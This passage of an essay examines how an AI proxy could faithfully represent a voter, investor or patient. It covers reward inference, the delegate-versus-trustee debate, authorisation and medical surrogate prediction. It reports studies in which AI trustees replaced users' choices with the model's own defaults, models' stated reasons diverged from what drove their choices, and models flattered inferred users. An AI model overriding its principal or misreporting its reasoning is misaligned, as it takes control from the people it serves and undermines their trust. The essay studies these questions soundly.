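Real votes like hers include the Squad's opposition to the border bill and the dissents from opposite sides in *Wynne*. A defender of matching can reply that the proxy will learn from its error once she corrects it. But the strong bill may come up only once, and if the proxy's vote changes what the leadership proposes next, one error can lead to others.

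### Many aims behind the same behaviour

Reward inference is meant to avoid this problem by estimating the aims behind someone's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

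This view is attractive because a person's aims can carry over to conditions that the record doesn't include. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not directly show the effects of a lower one. Economists therefore used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then calculated how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. A proxy faces a similar task when a bill is stronger than any the legislator has voted on.

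In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates this with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Someone who gains nothing from any outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is optimal for her, including ten votes against climate bills. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the zero function and selects one candidate, but it does not establish that the person has the aims that candidate describes.

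More plausible explanations are harder to rule out. Suppose the legislator is voting on a weak climate bill, and if it fails, the leadership will bring up a strong one next year. She may vote nay because she wants the strong bill, or because she cares mainly about her reputation among climate activists, who would applaud a nay on the weak bill but never forgive a nay on the strong one. The table gives the reward for each vote under each explanation. A reward received next year counts for 0.9 of its value today.

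| | Holding out | Protecting her reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Yea on the weak bill | 1 | 1 |
| Nay on the weak bill | 0 | 9 |
| Yea on the strong bill next year | 10 | 0 |
| Nay on the strong bill next year | 0 | −10 |
| Total for a nay now, if the strong bill follows | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Total for a nay now, if no strong bill follows | 0 | 9 |

Both explanations predict the same votes as long as the strong bill follows. A nay on the weak bill is worth 9 and a yea is worth 1, and next year a yea on the strong bill beats a nay by 10. Adding random shocks like those in the spatial model makes no difference, because the gaps between the options are the same under both explanations. But the predictions differ if the leadership announces that this is the last climate bill for a decade. A legislator who was holding out for the strong bill now votes for the weak one, because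 1 is better than 0, while a legislator who is protecting her reputation still votes nay.

The numbers in the right-hand column come from a general recipe. Choose any number h for each situation, then change every reward r to

r + 0.9 × h(next situation) − h(current situation)

Here h is 10 when the strong bill is on the floor and 0 otherwise. The legislator receives the extra value when her nay leads to the strong bill and gives it back when she votes on that bill, so her totals don't change. Rawat and Rust explain that reward functions related in this way produce the same behaviour under the original conditions but can lead to different predictions when the same actions have new consequences.

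### Opposite aims, identical votes

In these examples, the legislator is good at getting what she wants. Real people make mistakes, often systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this makes the problem much worse.

They treat a person's behaviour as p(R), where R is a reward function that represents what she wants and p is a planner that turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases and errors. They also assume that the observer can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach the observer nothing. A proxy in this position would have perfect predictive fidelity but would still have to work out which part of her behaviour comes from p and which from R.

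Without further assumptions, any reward function can fit, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the behaviour observed. Even opposite aims can fit. Let −p be a planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If p pursues its aims perfectly, −p defeats its own aims perfectly. For example, one legislator might want strong climate laws and always cast the vote that best advances them. Another might want no climate laws but always cast the vote that most damages her own cause. They would vote the same way on every possible bill, so no vote could distinguish them, although a final climate bill would distinguish the holdout from the legislator protecting her reputation.

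Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second legislator, even though that explanation seems ridiculous. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning p and R into −p and −R adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as one in which a person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule for what to do in each situation.

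A reasonable explanation of a real person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include that difference and many others like it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and a program's length also depends on the language it is written in. The argument about opposite aims is stronger, because it requires only a language that can express a minus sign briefly.

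In practice, nobody would think the legislator always acts against her own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge each other's aims and often agree in those judgments. They infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

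Spatial models make an assumption of this kind. They use a simple planner that votes for the option nearer the legislator's ideal point, apart from random shocks, and the ideal point describes her reward function. If she votes this way, her ten nays imply that she wants little or no cut in emissions. If she refuses weak bills, the same votes are compatible with an ideal cut of 60%. Choosing between the two proxies therefore requires an assumption about how she votes that can't be derived from the votes alone.

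### What can break the tie

A proxy may not need to know everything about the principal's aims. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine which reward functions cannot be distinguished using a source of data, and whether the differences between them matter for a particular use. The data are sufficient for that use if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. A proxy needs to know whether the principal is holding out for a strong bill or protecting a reputation if it might have to vote on a final bill, but not if it votes only on weak bills with strong ones to follow.

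More varied choices can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied people whose choices contain a known kind of randomness. They proved that observing such a person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, can resolve the ambiguity. In the climate example, a single vote on a bill with nothing to follow would be strong evidence. The proof still assumes a particular planner, so it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

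Economists often assume the reward of one action in each situation, for example by treating abstention as worth zero, and calculate the other rewards from the data. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. But some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits, so a designer can sometimes establish that a proxy's next vote is safe without knowing exactly what the principal wants.

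Later work extends the analysis. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers algorithms that make wrong assumptions about how people choose, and notes that even unlimited data usually leaves several reward functions possible. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people who don't discount the future at a constant rate, such as someone who plans to start saving next month but changes her mind when the month arrives.

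The simplest solution is often to ask the principal. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that when two possible states of the world would produce the same record but call for different actions, a direct statement can settle what a longer record can't. If the legislator says that the 20% bills are too weak, the proxy no longer has any reason to treat her as a moderate. To learn if she is holding out or protecting her reputation, it could ask whether she would accept the weak bill if no other were coming. Her answers are useful only if she is honest and knows her own mind, but that is much easier to assume than a complete theory of how she makes decisions.

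### Whether models that predict choices recover the reasons

If a proxy could work out the reasons from what it already knew about the principal, it would not need to ask. Language models are good at writing plausible reasons for almost any choice, but Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that plausibility is weak evidence that the reasons are right. A system could predict a choice from correlations and then give a convincing explanation without identifying the person's actual reasons.

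Such stories can be compared with official ones in Romania, where bills come with a statement of reasons, the *expunere de motive*. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* tests six language models on 15 bills. The models were given a description of each bill's changes to the law and were asked to write the most likely official reasons for them. Each model did this five times per bill, producing 450 texts in total. Another language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the official statement.

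Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three versions of Llama averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. All six did best on bills that followed a familiar template, such as those that carried out EU directives or amended procedures, which averaged 4.53. A bill to set aside money for a particular religious institution was among the hardest, averaging 3.93. On bills like this, the models tended to build reasons from general templates and missed the political motives specific to the bill. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right types of argument but supported them with invented article numbers, wrong dates and false references to institutions.

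The difference between easy and hard bills is larger than it looks, because the judge never gave a score below 3. But the judge tended to score longer texts higher, and the better models wrote much longer texts, so some of their advantage may be due to length. The official statements are also an imperfect answer key, because a government or legislator may have political reasons for funding a religious institution that it would never include in them. The study therefore tests whether models can reproduce a public justification, which is easier than finding out why someone supported the bill.

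*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) reports a more direct test with individuals. The researchers showed 94 Indian women three sunscreen products and asked them to rate how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 to 5, and to explain why. They coded each reason as for or against buying. A statistical model predicted the ratings from the women's backgrounds, their sunscreen habits and the product descriptions, with an average error of 0.86 points. Adding the women's own reasons reduced the error to 0.63. The women gave their reasons after their ratings, so some may have written reasons to fit the number they had just chosen, which would exaggerate the improvement.

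Pandey and Jajoo also had a language model guess the reasons without seeing the women's ratings or explanations. They tested these guesses on 30 difficult cases, using the same statistical model.

| Reasons supplied | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Shuffled from other answers | 1.85 |
| Guessed by the language model | 2.28 |

The guessed reasons led to worse predictions than giving no reasons. They usually went wrong by repeating a product's selling points as reasons to buy it. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her skin, but a simulated reason could count those ingredients in the product's favour. A proxy that treats the legislator as a moderate makes a similar error. It correctly identifies the size of the cut as her reason for voting nay but gets the direction of her objection wrong. Thirty difficult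 cases about sunscreen are too few to estimate how often this would happen with a political proxy, but they show that a fluent reason can make predictions worse.

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an AI to interview 139 homeowners about buying windows and doors, then built a digital twin of each person from the interview. Each twin predicted how that person would rate advertisements and rank marketing claims, and explained its answers. Twins whose explanations resembled the person's own made more accurate predictions.

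Deng and colleagues also gave the twins their owners' explanations for the rankings the twins had to predict. Agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. An explanation can give away part of a ranking, so the many remaining errors are more surprising than the large improvement. The twins may have erred partly because they reasoned too carefully. People often described a quick reaction to an advertisement, while their twins assessed it more analytically.

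Making a proxy think through its reasons before it votes can change the vote. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used three language models to simulate residents' choices about affordable housing. When the researchers asked for a rationale first, between 21% and 35% of the choices differed from those the same models made when asked directly. Asking for the rationale after the choice changed 4% of choices for Qwen, 1% for Gemma and 21% for Phi, so many of Phi's differences may have had little to do with giving the rationale first.

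The reasons a proxy gives may also differ from what drove its choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared language models' explicit accounts of their decisions with the patterns in their choices, and found that the accounts only partly reflected those patterns. A principal could therefore approve of a proxy's written reasons while the proxy votes on some other basis.

### Whether reasons matter apart from choices

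People's explanations of their own behaviour are not very reliable either. Wang cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after the experimenters had secretly altered the outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If the legislator partly made up her account of her vote afterwards, a proxy that reproduces it may be no closer to her real reasons than one that ignores it.

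This objection is much stronger against detailed explanations than against simple ones. The legislator may not know why one speech persuaded her and another didn't, or how much a colleague she dislikes influenced her. She is much less likely to be wrong about whether she finds a 20% cut too small or too large, and the proxy needs only that to vote correctly on the stronger bill.

A better reply for defenders of matching is that reasons matter only because of the choices they would produce. The vote against the 50% bill is an error of prediction, and a test that included hypothetical bills would have caught it. If two accounts of the legislator's aims led to the same vote on every possible bill, it is hard to see what she would lose if her proxy used the wrong one. Skalse and colleagues' result supports this reply, since ambiguity about someone's aims is harmless when it doesn't affect what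 the system does. On this view, a designer should ask for her reasons because they help predict votes she has not yet cast. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that asking would improve those predictions.

For a proxy that only casts votes, this seems right. It is harder to defend when the proxy does more, such as looking for amendments that would advance the legislator's aims better than anything she has thought of. The strong supporter of climate laws and the perfect saboteur of her own cause cast identical votes, but a proxy that pursued their aims competently would strengthen the bill for one and weaken it for the other. A proxy that votes correctly can also do harm if it has to explain the vote and gets the reason wrong. If it wrongly tells the sponsors of a 20% bill that the legislator found the cut too large, they may come back with 10%.

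A defender of matching can answer that amendments and explanations are choices too, and that a good proxy would match those as well. But then a voting record is not enough to train or test the proxy, because the ten nays don't show which amendments she would have written or what she would have told the sponsors.

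## The view that a proxy should serve the principal's interests

A proxy that matched every vote, amendment and explanation would also copy the principal's mistakes. If an investor would support a merger because she has misread the price, a proxy that predicts her perfectly would support it too. Some people think the proxy should vote against the merger, even if it knows she would have voted for it.

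### Burke's speech at Bristol

The best-known defence of this view is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave in November 1774, just after the city had elected him to the House of Commons. Bristol's other member had told voters that their instructions should bind their representatives, which would make a representative a delegate. Burke argued that a representative should instead be a trustee. He accepted that voters' wishes should carry great weight and that he should always put their interest before his own. But he thought he also owed them his judgement, and that he would betray them if he gave it up to please them.

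Burke's reason was that governing takes reasoning, which happens in Parliament. Voters who issue instructions decide before the debate has begun, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. An AI proxy is in a similar position when it has read a long shareholder proposal and the investor hasn't. Instructions also may not express what voters want. Burke had previously sat for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and did what he told them.

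Burke also argued that a member of Parliament should serve the good of the whole nation, even against the interests of Bristol. That argument doesn't support this view of proxies, because an AI that voted against an investor's interests for the good of the economy would not be serving its principal.

The other member held that a representative's will should give way to the voters' will. Burke conceded that this would be right if government were only a matter of will. The disagreement therefore depends on how many questions have answers that better judgement can find. The question of whether a merger price is fair is closer to that kind than the question of whether to accept lower returns in exchange for lower emissions.

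Trustees can also judge badly or serve themselves. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." Trustees are harder to check than delegates, because they can defend any departure from the voters' wishes as good judgement.

### Why a faithful trustee can predict badly

A trustee may be doing its job even if it often votes differently from its principal, whereas a delegate with the same record is failing. For example, the investor may lack information that would change her vote. She may be undecided, in which case the proxy has no choice to match. She may also know what would be best for her over ten years and still prefer whatever pays this year.

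Suppose a week's reading would change 15 of the principal's 100 votes. A trustee that votes as she would after the reading matches 85 of the votes she would actually cast. A poor trustee that departs from her on 15 other votes also matches 85, but it matches only 70 of the votes she would cast after the reading. Both trustees have the same predictive fidelity, which is lower than that of a delegate that copies 95 of her votes, mistakes included.

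Researchers can observe informed opinions directly, but doing so is expensive. One method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A representative group answers a questionnaire, studies balanced material, discusses the issue and answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that these polls often change average opinion substantially.

Study and deliberation sometimes barely change a group's overall opinion. In a 2017 South Korean poll, participants considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57.0% of those who took a side favoured resuming at first, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but as a group they would have gained little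 from a trustee that voted on their informed opinions rather than their initial ones.

### What the principal would want if she knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a more ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

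Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. The last condition matters when people have desires they reject. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says it is because Steve hurts other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

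This is different from a forecast, which, if accurate, would be that Fred chooses box A. When a reader asked whether the method extends trends in what people have wanted, Yudkowsky described something closer to an experiment on a detailed model of a mind. The experimenter gives the model new knowledge, lets it think for a year, and sees what it then wants.

A forecast would also include influences the person would not want to count. If the investor takes a job at an oil company, she may come to oppose climate proposals just because her colleagues do. A good forecast would allow for that, but her extrapolated volition would leave it out if she didn't want her opinions to change that way. Her later choices will show whether a forecast was right, but she may never do the reading that would test a claim about her volition.

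Yudkowsky designed the method for a superintelligent AI acting on the wishes that humanity as a whole would share, and he was more cautious about people acting for each other. He calls an extrapolation more distant the harder it would be to explain to the person. The distance is short in Fred's case, because he would agree about the diamond as soon as he looked in the boxes. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, and should accept Fred's answer if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. A proxy that followed this rule could correct the investor's misreading of the merger price but not override her considered opinion of climate policy.

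Longer extrapolations can produce wishes that no longer reflect the person's own at all. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. Enough education might turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, but acting on the scientist's wishes would be an odd way to help the hunter-gatherer.

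### Testing delegates and trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two roles using language models. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The models then voted on behalf of these people on 15 issues. Experts broadly agree on five of the issues, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, while the other ten, such as immigration and abortion, are contested. Each proposal also had a reversed version, on which a yes vote meant the opposite.

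As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person in the short term and in the long term, from 0 to 100. The value of each option was

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Here α is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes for the option with the higher value.

One of the fictional voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. If α, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.8, no wins by 70 to 58. If α is 0.2, yes wins by 67 to 55. As Maria's delegate, Claude predicted a no vote.

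In a second method, the models scored each option for six consecutive five-year periods. The trustee multiplied each period's score by a discount factor, d, once for every earlier period. If d is 1, benefits more than 25 years away count as much as immediate ones, and if d is 0.5, they count 1/32 as much.

Fulay and colleagues asked each model whether it would support each proposal, without mentioning any voter, and took the answer as the model's default. The table shows how often votes on the contested issues matched that default.

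| Model | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for increasing immigration, which all four models favoured by default, rose from an average of 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees.

On the issues with expert consensus, trustees generally agreed more with the experts than delegates did. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Acting as a trustee instead of a delegate raised overall agreement with experts by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but slightly lowered it for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food every time, but when the proposal was reversed, it voted to ban the food 97% of the time.

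The shift was far larger for some voters than for others. On contested issues, Republicans' agreement with the model's default rose from 19% to nearly 62%. For independents it rose from 78% to 81%, and for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points to about 24. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. On the consensus issues, agreement with the experts also rose, from 68% to 87% for Republicans and from 79% to 88% for poorer voters.

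### Interests or the model's opinions

People's long-term interests may be more alike than their opinions. If so, models acting as good trustees would narrow the gap between the parties, but so would models that just voted for their own default positions. We can't tell from the consensus issues which happened, because the models' defaults on them almost always matched the experts' positions. A better test would use issues on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

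Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of a voter's interests. Most economists favour free trade because of its overall effects, but a steelworker whose job depends on a tariff may be better off if the tariff stays.

The way the trustees scored benefits causes a further problem. Margaret, another fictional voter, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40. Yes scores higher whatever the value of α, so the difference between the two votes isn't due to short-sightedness on Margaret's part.

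The trustee differs from Yudkowsky's method because it was asked how the policy would benefit Margaret, which left little room for her opinion of what governments should do. Yudkowsky's method might well produce a no, since Margaret could know everything about pensions and still object to them on principle. The experiment therefore tests a narrow idea of her interests, centred on her own welfare.

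Fulay and colleagues published the final version in March 2026, but the models they used are now old. The voters were fictional, so nobody measured a real voter's interests or could check the delegates' predictions. The results show how these models voted when asked to consider someone's welfare, but not whether anyone would have been better off.

### Newer tests of informed opinion

To vote on people's informed opinions, a trustee would need to predict how information changes their minds. More recent studies test this ability. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. Five language models received 13 facts about each participant and answered the poll's questions before and after reading balanced briefings.

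On questions about the opposing party, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became 0.50 points more hostile. The participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real ones, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini read about pasta, gardening and chess instead, their simulated participants became 0.75 points less hostile, so the models could change their answers without reading any relevant argument. The comparison isn't perfect, because the real participants also discussed the issues with each other.

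Jang and colleagues found similar problems with six models, including GPT-6-sol. They built 498 agents from survey records from the Korean nuclear poll. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points, although the same stage of the real poll had raised it slightly. After a simulated discussion, a majority of agents favored stopping construction with every model.

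These agents were given only a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. A proxy that had interviewed its principal might do better, but neither study tested one. There is little evidence that a language model can predict what a particular person would think after a week of reading.

The default views that a trustee may rely on are also hard to determine. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models leaned progressive on the general questions of a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire but were closer to the centre on actual Swiss referendums. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models' answers barely changed when the person asking was "an ordinary American", but moved about 13 times as far when the question's wording suggested that the person was conservative.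 A trustee's vote could therefore depend on how its instructions are worded.

AI delegates can also express the model's opinions instead of the user's. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of real users. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes about a user were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suggest that the agents were expressing the model's own view where they should have used what they knew about the person.

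### Paternalism and flattery

Critics call trustees paternalistic because they override people's choices for their own good. Even Yudkowsky dislikes this kind of help, and writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. An AI trustee could override the choices of millions of people at once, and Fulay and colleagues warn that this would give model providers a great deal of power. In their experiment, Republicans and poorer voters would have lost the most control over their votes.

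Supporters of trustees reply that a delegate can be a flatterer. Burke ended his speech by promising Bristol's voters a faithful friend, since "a flatterer you do not wish for." People sometimes approve of AI behavior that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users in ways they would later regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this than to conversations in general. A proxy trained to please its principal could learn to cause similar harm.

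A delegate can also entrench a mistake. If the investor misread the price when she voted on past mergers, a delegate that learned from those votes will repeat the error whenever a similar merger comes up. She is then less likely to discover the error, because she no longer reads the proposals herself.

Flattery from an AI doesn't always reinforce a person's initial leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed decisions with an AI before making them. The AI's replies were measurably flattering, but on average the conversations moved people away from their initial leaning, perhaps because the AI also raised points they had overlooked. An AI can therefore help people correct their mistakes while leaving the decision to them.

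The case for overriding a principal is weaker when she is available to answer questions, because a proxy that notices the misread price can tell the investor and ask for her vote. The case is stronger when the proxy has good reason to think she would change her vote as soon as she saw the correct figure, and she either can't be reached or doesn't want to hear about hundreds of minor proposals.

The argument is much weaker when the disagreement is about values, where Burke's own concession favours the voter. The weight Maria gives to the future is one such value. Her trustee votes for universal healthcare with α at 0.4 and against it with α at 0.6. More information about healthcare might change the scores, but it would not determine how much next year should matter to her compared with the next thirty years.

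## The view that a proxy must be authorised and open to correction

Some people think Maria should choose how much weight her proxy gives to the future, or leave that choice to a proxy she has appointed and can dismiss. They regard representation as a relation between two parties, like the one between a client and a lawyer. A stranger who knows exactly what instructions a client would give isn't the client's lawyer until the client hires him. On this view, an AI that perfectly forecasts Maria's votes doesn't represent her if she never agreed to it.

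### Pitkin's distinctions

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set the terms of this debate in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several meanings of "representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises them. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gains the position, such as an election. Accountability is the power of the people represented to punish or remove the representative. A representative can also resemble people by sharing their interests or experiences, stand for them as a symbol if they accept the representative as one, or act for them by advancing their interests.

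Predictive accuracy is closest to representation by resemblance. A proxy whose votes match an investor's resembles her, at least in how it votes. Accuracy can also amount to acting for her if her interests are simply what she prefers, but not if a trustee could know them better than she does. It does not establish that she authorised the proxy or can hold it to account, because a forecast of her votes is equally accurate whether she signed up for it, has never heard of it, or has asked the company to switch it off.

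Authorisation and accountability aren't enough for faithful representation either. Pitkin observed that they set no standard for how a representative should behave. A member who wins a fair election and then skips every vote still holds the seat. Pitkin's own account therefore also requires the representative to serve the principal's interests, and it gives the principal something like a veto. The representative must treat the principal as "capable of action and judgment" and act so that the principal doesn't object. The principal's wishes need not determine every decision, but they must be able to make a difference. Suppose an AI votes an investor's shares in favour of a merger, as she would have done, and she then objects to a machine voting them at all. The AI predicted her choice correctly, but on Pitkin's account it would fail as her representative if it kept voting her shares.

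Some later theorists think people can have representatives they never appointed. Jane Mansbridge points out that legislators sometimes act for people in other districts, who cannot vote for or against them. Wendy Salkin argues that someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if the representative doesn't know it. If a company counted an AI's forecasts as its investors' votes, the AI would have this kind of influence without anyone's consent. Salkin distinguishes such influence from authorisation, which people have to grant consciously. Given how people use the word "represent", it is therefore too strong to say that the AI represents nobody. It is easier to defend the claim that nobody has given the AI the right to use its influence.

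Mansbridge also describes a way for accuracy and authorisation to work together. People can choose a representative who already wants what they want, then expect ongoing explanations, instead of watching the representative closely and punishing bad behaviour. A record of accurate predictions would help an investor choose, but she would still have to make the choice herself.

### Choosing for patients who can't speak

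When a patient loses the ability to decide and has left no instructions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, either someone the patient named or the next of kin in a fixed order. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. Since accuracy is the official aim, medicine is a good place to find out whether representing someone faithfully requires anything more.

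In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke followed by months in a coma. Surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia research, found a similar median of 71%, although individual results ranged from 33% to 100%.

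Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those selected by state rules. If only matching mattered, a patient would, on average, gain nothing by naming her sister instead of her husband. Yet few people would conclude that doctors may ignore her choice and ask her husband. A defender of matching can reply that patients name the people they expect to predict well. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence for this. Only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. For about a fifth of patients, then, who decides seems to matter for reasons other than accuracy.

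Even 68% may exaggerate how much surrogates know. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 patients and their surrogates, who considered four scenarios about strokes. In one, the patient could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' choices, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a rule that everyone wants it would have done slightly better. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Surrogates predicted the drug for 97.5% of patients too, so chance alone would have produced agreement in 95.1% of cases:

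(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the other scenarios, kappa was as low as −0.02.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on life-saving treatment. Based on surveys of the American public, the rule assumed that patients want such treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. In scenarios that the surveys covered, the rule correctly predicted 78.5% of patients' choices, compared with 78.4% for surrogates, even though it ignored everything about the individual. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their overall 68%. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that ethicists would have to decide whether it matters more which decisions doctors carry out or who makes them.

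### From a survey to a digital twin

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about their backgrounds and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use a patient's age, sex, religion and other characteristics to estimate what that patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which they set aside only if there is compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values. The model would be equally accurate in all three roles, but the surrogate would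 have much less authority under a strong default.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor based on a language model. Its developers would train the model further on a patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. They illustrate the idea with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on a survey might indicate that most women like her would refuse it, while one trained on her own writing might indicate that she would want it.

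So far, researchers have tested only parts of this proposal. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from information likely to be in medical records, and a third from more detailed personal preferences. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their own partners did.

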